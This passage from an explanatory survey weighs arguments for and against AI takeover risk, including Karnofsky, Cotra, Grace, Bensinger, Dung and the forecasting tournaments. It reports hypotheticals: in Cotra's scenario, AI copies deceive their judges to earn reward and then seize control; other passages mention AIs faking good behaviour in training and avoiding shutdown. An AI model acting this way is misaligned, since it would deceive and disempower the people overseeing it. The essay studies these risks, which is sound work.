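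Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he thinks such a large population would probably find some way to keep itself running, perhaps with the help of human allies. He also doesn't expect a balance of power between companies and governments to help if their AI systems all side with one another.

Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems would coordinate to overthrow humanity. He states this assumption openly and leaves the reasons for it to other essays. If the systems serve rival owners or have unrelated goals, a hundred million of them are no more a single faction than a hundred million people are.

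AI systems might act together partly because they could all be copies of the same model. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of task and rewards it according to human judgements and other measures of performance. Alex learns to appear safe at all times and to deceive its judges where that earns a higher reward. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. The copies change the world so quickly that people can't keep track of what the copies are doing and can only reward them when things seem to be going well.

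Cotra argues that at that point Alex would do better to take control than to keep pleasing people, whether its goal is reward or something else. If people caught an early attempt and penalised it, Alex might simply learn to be more patient.

Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not on three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce such models, and the companies take only the most basic precautions against a takeover. She assumes racing and minimal precautions to show what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, not because she believes those assumptions. In her story, decades of innovation also happen in months, which is faster than she expects, so Garfinkel and Thorstad could object to it as written. She expects the conclusion to hold in slower, messier versions. Their objections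 apply less to Karnofsky's headcount argument, since it requires no leap in intelligence, although diminishing returns could slow later growth in the number of AIs.

A more serious obstacle for this account is that people have to hand over the authority. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, which is where Ngo's argument begins.

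If they are right, AI systems will gain control of factories, budgets and weapons only as fast as cautious organisations give it to them, and people will have time to notice problems. But a company that runs millions of copies of an AI system on its own servers doesn't have to wait for anyone else to reorganise. Even a slow handover could end with AI in charge of nearly everything.

### Where human power comes from

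Grace disagrees with the many introductions to the subject that start from the idea that humans rule the other species because they are more intelligent. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a present-day American of average ability. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, whereas Bob can have drinks delivered from other continents. Bob owes little of this to his own intelligence. He owes it to the discoveries of all the people who lived between them, and to banks, the internet and other means of coordination.

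An AI somewhat more intelligent than the best human is therefore comparable to one exceptional person, and shouldn't be expected to do what a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. This is a strong objection to the idea that a single, slightly superhuman system could take over. It is a weaker objection to a system as far beyond humans as Bostrom imagines, and it may even support the case for danger from many systems. Grace guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. Its place in society might hold it back, since AI systems may have no legal rights and earn no wages, with the proceeds of their work going to human owners.

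Grace also argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have AI tools. An AI agent that made art would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 with an image generator. Agents do have the advantage that they can consider the final goal at every step and don't have to stop to operate a tool. But stopping matters little when the task is important. Someone making a large financial decision can take the time to use a calculator. Employers who can't verify an AI's goals also have a reason to prefer people with tools. This objection gets weaker as the tools themselves become agents, which was already happening by 2026.

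Intelligence may also matter less for power than believers assume. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't control them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to show much. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, which suggests that people's abilities can differ widely.

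On some tasks there is little room to improve on humans. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. But Grace guesses that there is a lot of room overall, and in a struggle for power it is enough to be better than the opponent.

Taking control of everything might also require more effort than it is worth. Grace uses herself as an example. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe would no doubt help, but it is so difficult that the idea is laughable. An AI would choose to take over only if doing so were so much easier for it that it became the best option. Grace regards how much effort it would take as an empirical question.

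Whether AI could take control also depends on how much AI labour there is. Grace writes that systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Grace also objects that only the labour AI systems direct towards their own power counts. Suppose there were 300 million copies of a human-level system, that one in ten had goals of its own, and that each of those could secretly spend a tenth of its time on them. That would equal the full-time work of three million people, or thirty Manhattan Projects. The fractions are invented, but they illustrate how a hundredfold cut to Karnofsky's headcount could still leave a formidable number.

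### The corporations parody

Grace ends her list with a parody that replaces superhuman AI with corporations in the argument. Corporations are goal-directed because that is profitable. Their goals differ from human goals, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that people would want. They can do things far beyond any individual's abilities, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, corporations would be expected to take the future out of human hands. They do cause real problems, but people generally don't consider them an existential threat.

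She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She says the original argument would then have to include these points, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. She is right that the outline omits them, but Karnofsky's essay suggests differences that could be added. A corporation has to recruit and train its employees one by one, they work at human speed, and they can refuse an order, resign or call the police. A developer can copy a trained AI system by the million, and the copies might do none of those things. An argument that included these differences as premises would no longer apply to corporations.

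Whether AI could take control would, however, depend on how well it can manage without people. As long as humans maintain the power stations, chip factories and data centres, AI systems need human cooperation much as a corporation does. That dependence will weaken if robots take over the work. A corporation that replaced most of its staff with AI would also lose some of the human restraint that makes the corporation parody reassuring.

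### How humanity might survive

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years and find four main ways, each with difficulties.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | AI has improved quickly, and human-level systems might be dangerous enough |
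| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each company and country has a reason to continue while its rivals do |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity | AI and people would compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Safety methods would have to be almost perfect for a very long time |

An accident might lead to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. Alignment would only require AI to be indifferent to people. But if indifferent systems left for space, developers would go back to working on systems that stayed and were useful.

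A catastrophe requires all four stories to fail, so their conditional probabilities of failure multiply, as in Carlsmith's arithmetic. If each story had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out a significant risk. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the other side, but he is disputing a rapid intelligence explosion, and AI could become extremely powerful over thousands of years without one.

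Cappelen and colleagues count three outcomes as failures to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so great that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith's estimate includes that future because humanity would be disempowered in it.

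Extinction is much harder to bring about than disempowerment. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes a study he and two colleagues did at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, starting from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out.

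They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. They found a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, though a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world.

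These findings are evidence against confident predictions that AI will kill everyone. They are much weaker evidence that people would keep control, because a government can lose a war while most of its citizens are still alive. The survivors in Vermeer's calculation could rebuild only if the AI that attacked them was no longer there to stop them.

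## The dispute over whether any statement counts as canonical

Many objections, including Vermeer's, weaken some versions of the argument but barely affect others. A critic therefore has to choose which version to answer, and believers can often reply that they hold a different one. A canonical statement would solve that problem, but people who ask for one have wanted different things: premises and a conclusion, a text that represents what believers think, a mathematical model, or a case that changes minds.

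### Premises and a conclusion

In 2023 Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of considerations. Chalmers answered that he saw plenty of relevant points but no clear central chain of reasoning.

Rob Bensinger, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), tried to supply one. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. His argument concerns "STEM-level" AGI, meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. In outline:

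1. Such systems, once they understand their situation, will want to kill all humans if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
2. They won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Within a few years, developers will make them capable of killing everyone.
4. If a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is very unlikely to come first, then, given the premises above, early systems will very probably kill everyone.
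5. Such a breakthrough is very unlikely to come first.

Bensinger calls the first three premises "strong defaults", and his argument depends heavily on how strong they are. Someone who gave each of them an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together only about a 51% chance, which is not "very likely". He anticipates this objection, and one of his answers is to define a strong default as one strong enough to make the fourth premise true, but that makes the defaults harder to accept.

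Bensinger also says that people's actual reason for expecting ruin "isn't a crisp deductive argument". They have updated on many lines of evidence, and the evidence that mattered most differs from person to person. He adapted the argument for Chalmers's readers. It focuses on human survival because anyone can see why that matters, though he thinks it more important that AI would probably create nothing of value in our place. He published it without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it. Critics therefore have a specific argument to attack, but they could refute it without removing anyone's main reason for worrying.

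In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung wrote that there was still no canonical and detailed exposition. He thought criticism had suffered too, because academics have little incentive to write careful objections to blog posts. He offered an argument of his own, in which every premise has the same deadline of 2100:

1. Humanity will be capable of building AI that could permanently disempower it.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI, someone will build it.
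3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version.
4. If someone builds a misaligned version, some misaligned version will try to disempower humanity.
5. If one tries, it will succeed.

The conclusion is that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. The argument is valid, so if all five premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as the five premises together. A reader who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and can't consistently give the conclusion less.

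A reader whose probabilities for the premises multiply to 5% has shown only that the risk is at least 5%, and Carlsmith's total is likewise a minimum. The risk could well be higher, because humanity might lose power in some other way. People might, for example, gradually hand every important decision to AI systems that never tried to take power.

Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense, meaning that an AI capable of disempowering humanity would succeed if it tried. That makes his last premise true almost by definition, so the argument depends mainly on his first. He supports the first mainly by pointing to scaling, since models have kept gaining abilities as they have grown and been trained on more data. He also holds that even many systems short of AGI could disempower humanity. Anyone persuaded by Grace's account of where human power comes from will reject that first premise.

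MIRI has since made its case to a wider public in *The Problem*, which it put on its website in February 2025. *The Problem* argues that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, that the goals will very probably be wrong, and that this would be lethal. It adds that aggressive policy could still prevent the catastrophe. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction without such a policy at "upward of 90%". When MIRI reposted it on the forum LessWrong that August, one commenter objected that it made invalid arguments about how fast AI would improve. The commenter argued that if people first had three years to work with near-human systems, it would be much harder to say whether a takeover was likely. The commenter would have been less critical if *The Problem* had concluded that the risk is very large and survival uncertain.

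That autumn Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) introduced it sympathetically, and its writer also saw a "non-trivial chance" of AI killing everyone. A hostile review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, complains that the book offers parables in place of arguments. The book relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but gave them other desires. In the same way, training might give an AI goals nobody chose. The reviewer accepts the analogy as an aid to intuition but says the book mostly ignores the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning. A reader replied that the arguments may be in the online appendices, in which case a critic who has read only the book hasn't seen the full case.

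### A text that represents believers

An explicit argument is of limited use to a critic if few people hold it. In December 2023 Matthew Barnett, in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked effective altruists (EAs) for the best article or set of articles arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%. He disagreed with most EAs and wanted to quote the view he was answering.

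Carlsmith's report seemed comprehensive enough to Barnett, but its original 5% estimate was lower than those of many people he hoped to address. He also couldn't tell whether Carlsmith had later raised the estimate because of new arguments or because he found the old ones stronger. The low estimate alone doesn't disqualify the report, since two people can accept the same premises and assign them different probabilities. But a critic needs to know what moves someone from 5% to 30%, and Carlsmith wrote the report before he raised his estimate, so it can't explain the increase.

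After reading the replies, Barnett leaned towards two other texts that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had suggested: Cotra's post about the fictional company Magma, and Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, on whether an AI might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. He thought researchers were still broadly comfortable endorsing them, and that Google DeepMind's safety team seemed to consider Cotra's post closest to its own view. He passed over Yudkowsky's writings, which he disagreed with even more, because they had already attracted plenty of criticism.

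The two texts Barnett prefers cover less ground than Carlsmith's six premises, since both are mainly about how training could produce an AI that deceives people and what it might do next. His own disagreements went well beyond those topics. He accepted that AI would eventually be goal-directed and able to defeat humanity, which many critics deny, but he doubted that AI systems would unite against people, that developers would get only one chance to align them, and that losing control would be as bad as believers suppose. He thought a benign AI takeover was very likely even if alignment succeeded.

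Barnett and Greenblatt also disagreed about how bad a takeover would be. Greenblatt guessed that a future run by AIs that had seized power would have perhaps 10–30% of the value of one under human control, and a future run by aliens 50–90%. Barnett suspected that such estimates reflect a bias towards beings that evolved. Carlsmith had thought little about this question, so a text chosen to represent believers could still leave out a question that Barnett particularly wanted to debate.

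### A mathematical model

The economist Tyler Cowen asked instead for a mathematical model. The forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes a 2023 podcast interview in which he said that anyone can inspect the models for COVID and climate change, decide whether to accept them and check them against data. For AI, he said, "there isn't a single model done" after some twenty years of serious discussion. He invited people worried about AI to publish their models and assumptions.

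One reader of the post pointed to Carlsmith's multiplication of probabilities but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another had built a small simulation in which alignment improves, then collapses once AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. That reader reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. A third thought that nobody knew enough about future AI to model it, so mathematics would only give a false impression of knowledge.

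Cowen's comparison is fair to the extent that anyone who builds a model has to state their assumptions. But epidemiologists can fit their models to data from past epidemics, and nobody has such data on AI takeovers. The simulation shows this difficulty, because the collapse it produces follows from its author's assumptions about deception and oversight. Turner's and Tarsney's theorems are rigorous, but they cover only the step from having goals to seeking power, and only for idealised agents.

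Economists have built models that include the risk, but these models can't be used to estimate its size. In one of Charles Jones's examples, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. Jones values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption, a ratio that rises as people get richer. Using AI remains worthwhile until this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 in this example. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%.

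Jones's model can show how much risk might be worth taking, and how much that depends on the value of extra wealth. But the 1% is an assumption. Cowen wanted a model that would show how the world is supposed to end, and thereby give some reason for choosing one number over another.

Probability may also be a poor way to express what people don't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and that three others might. You could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, counting only the side you know about, or at 4/6, counting every side that might have one. In the mathematics that CSET recommends, the lower figure is called belief and the higher one plausibility, and the gap between them shows how much is unknown. A single probability of doom hides that gap,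 so two people who agree about both figures for AI might still argue because one quotes the lower and the other the higher.

### A case that changes minds

A compelling argument that AI poses an existential risk should persuade well-informed sceptics who give it enough time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a large attempt to test this. Over four months in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) forecast risks to humanity in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Superforecasters and AI experts still ended far apart, with median estimates of 0.38% and 3% respectively for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

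A smaller study, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, followed in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall wasn't clearly due to persuasion, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after the release of GPT-4.

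These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's because the study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. A world in which AI ruled a large human population would not have counted.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the lasting disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not a good explanation. The groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. They searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to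 21.5.

They disagreed much more about the decades after that. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and a halving of the population, and the worried group gave 40%. Several sceptics also considered their own low estimates for this century worryingly high, including one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

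The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to expect the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. They said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more. The worried group gave theoretical reasoning more weight and thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. If these assumptions are the source of the disagreement, a clearer list of premises won't resolve it, because the sceptics doubt that long lists of premises are a good guide to the future.

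The record since then doesn't show whose general outlook is better. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that everyone had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. But across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much existential risk they expected. The error about the Olympiad weakens the sceptics' expectation of slow change, but it is only weak evidence about whether capable AI would turn against people.

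*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes how Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, came to take the subject seriously. In January 2025 he debated Yudkowsky for three hours, arguing mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now calls this a "layer-1" argument, one that comes to mind at once and has well-known rebuttals, which need answers of their own. He read Soares and Yudkowsky's book within 24 hours and found it better than he expected. He still doesn't argue for any particular level of risk and says he is far too uncertain to try.

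The book was one of several influences on Gowers. A fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, had given up research to work on AI safety after winning a Fields Medal and had asked him to join an advisory panel. Gowers had also learned disturbing details of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Part of the case that moved him doesn't require a high estimate of the risk. He notes that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similarly modest argument that precautions are justified by even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive. The sceptic who thought 1% a high risk could accept this argument without changing any forecast.

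Nielsen (2025) suggests in *ASI existential risk* that a fully convincing argument may be too much to expect. If someone had published a convincing proof around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, people would have been much less likely to build them. A convincing enough argument about AI would likewise lead people to avert the disaster. This explains how the arguments for a real danger could all be vague, but the arguments for an imaginary danger would be vague too.

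### Several cases, or none

Some people who take the risk seriously don't rely on a single argument. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes objections to each argument. One resembles Grace's outline and another is Ngo's second species argument, but others don't require an AI with goals of its own, such as the argument that AI will help people develop catastrophic weapons. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues divide the danger into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AI. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, treats loss of control as one risk among many. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the raw power that superintelligence would give anyone who had it, and that people who find rogue AI implausible have therefore been too quick to dismiss the whole risk. Critics can fairly reply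 that a list lets its defenders move to the next item whenever someone refutes one, and that each item has to be plausible by itself. AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often describe the same scenarios or use the same evidence, so readers can't add up their probabilities.

Others reject the case altogether. In the 2023 Munk Debate, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that engineers would build in safe objectives. Mitchell doubted that a machine could be smart enough to defeat humanity yet fail to understand what people meant. Proponents answer LeCun by citing instrumental convergence and the difficulty of giving an AI specific goals. They answer Mitchell that an AI could understand what people want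 without caring about it. Later dismissals often address narrower claims. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts many real risks from AI but not extinction by 2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with a scenario in which AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030. Someone could agree with both about those dates and still accept Carlsmith's argument, which covers the period up to 2070.

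Other critics object to the people and interests behind the argument. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, call it part of an ideology with roots in eugenics, and say this ideology draws attention away from the harm AI companies do now. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the industry for imposing the story and the press for not questioning it. The usual reply is that an argument's history can explain why people believe it but can't show that a premise is false. Some of the people raising the alarm also have no stake in the industry. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) reports that 42 mathematicians wrote to the society's president because they could see for themselves how fast AI was advancing. Their testimony is a good answer to the charge that the companies have exaggerated what their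 systems can do, but it helps less in deciding whether those systems would seek power, which mathematicians are no better placed to judge than Gebru or Ball.
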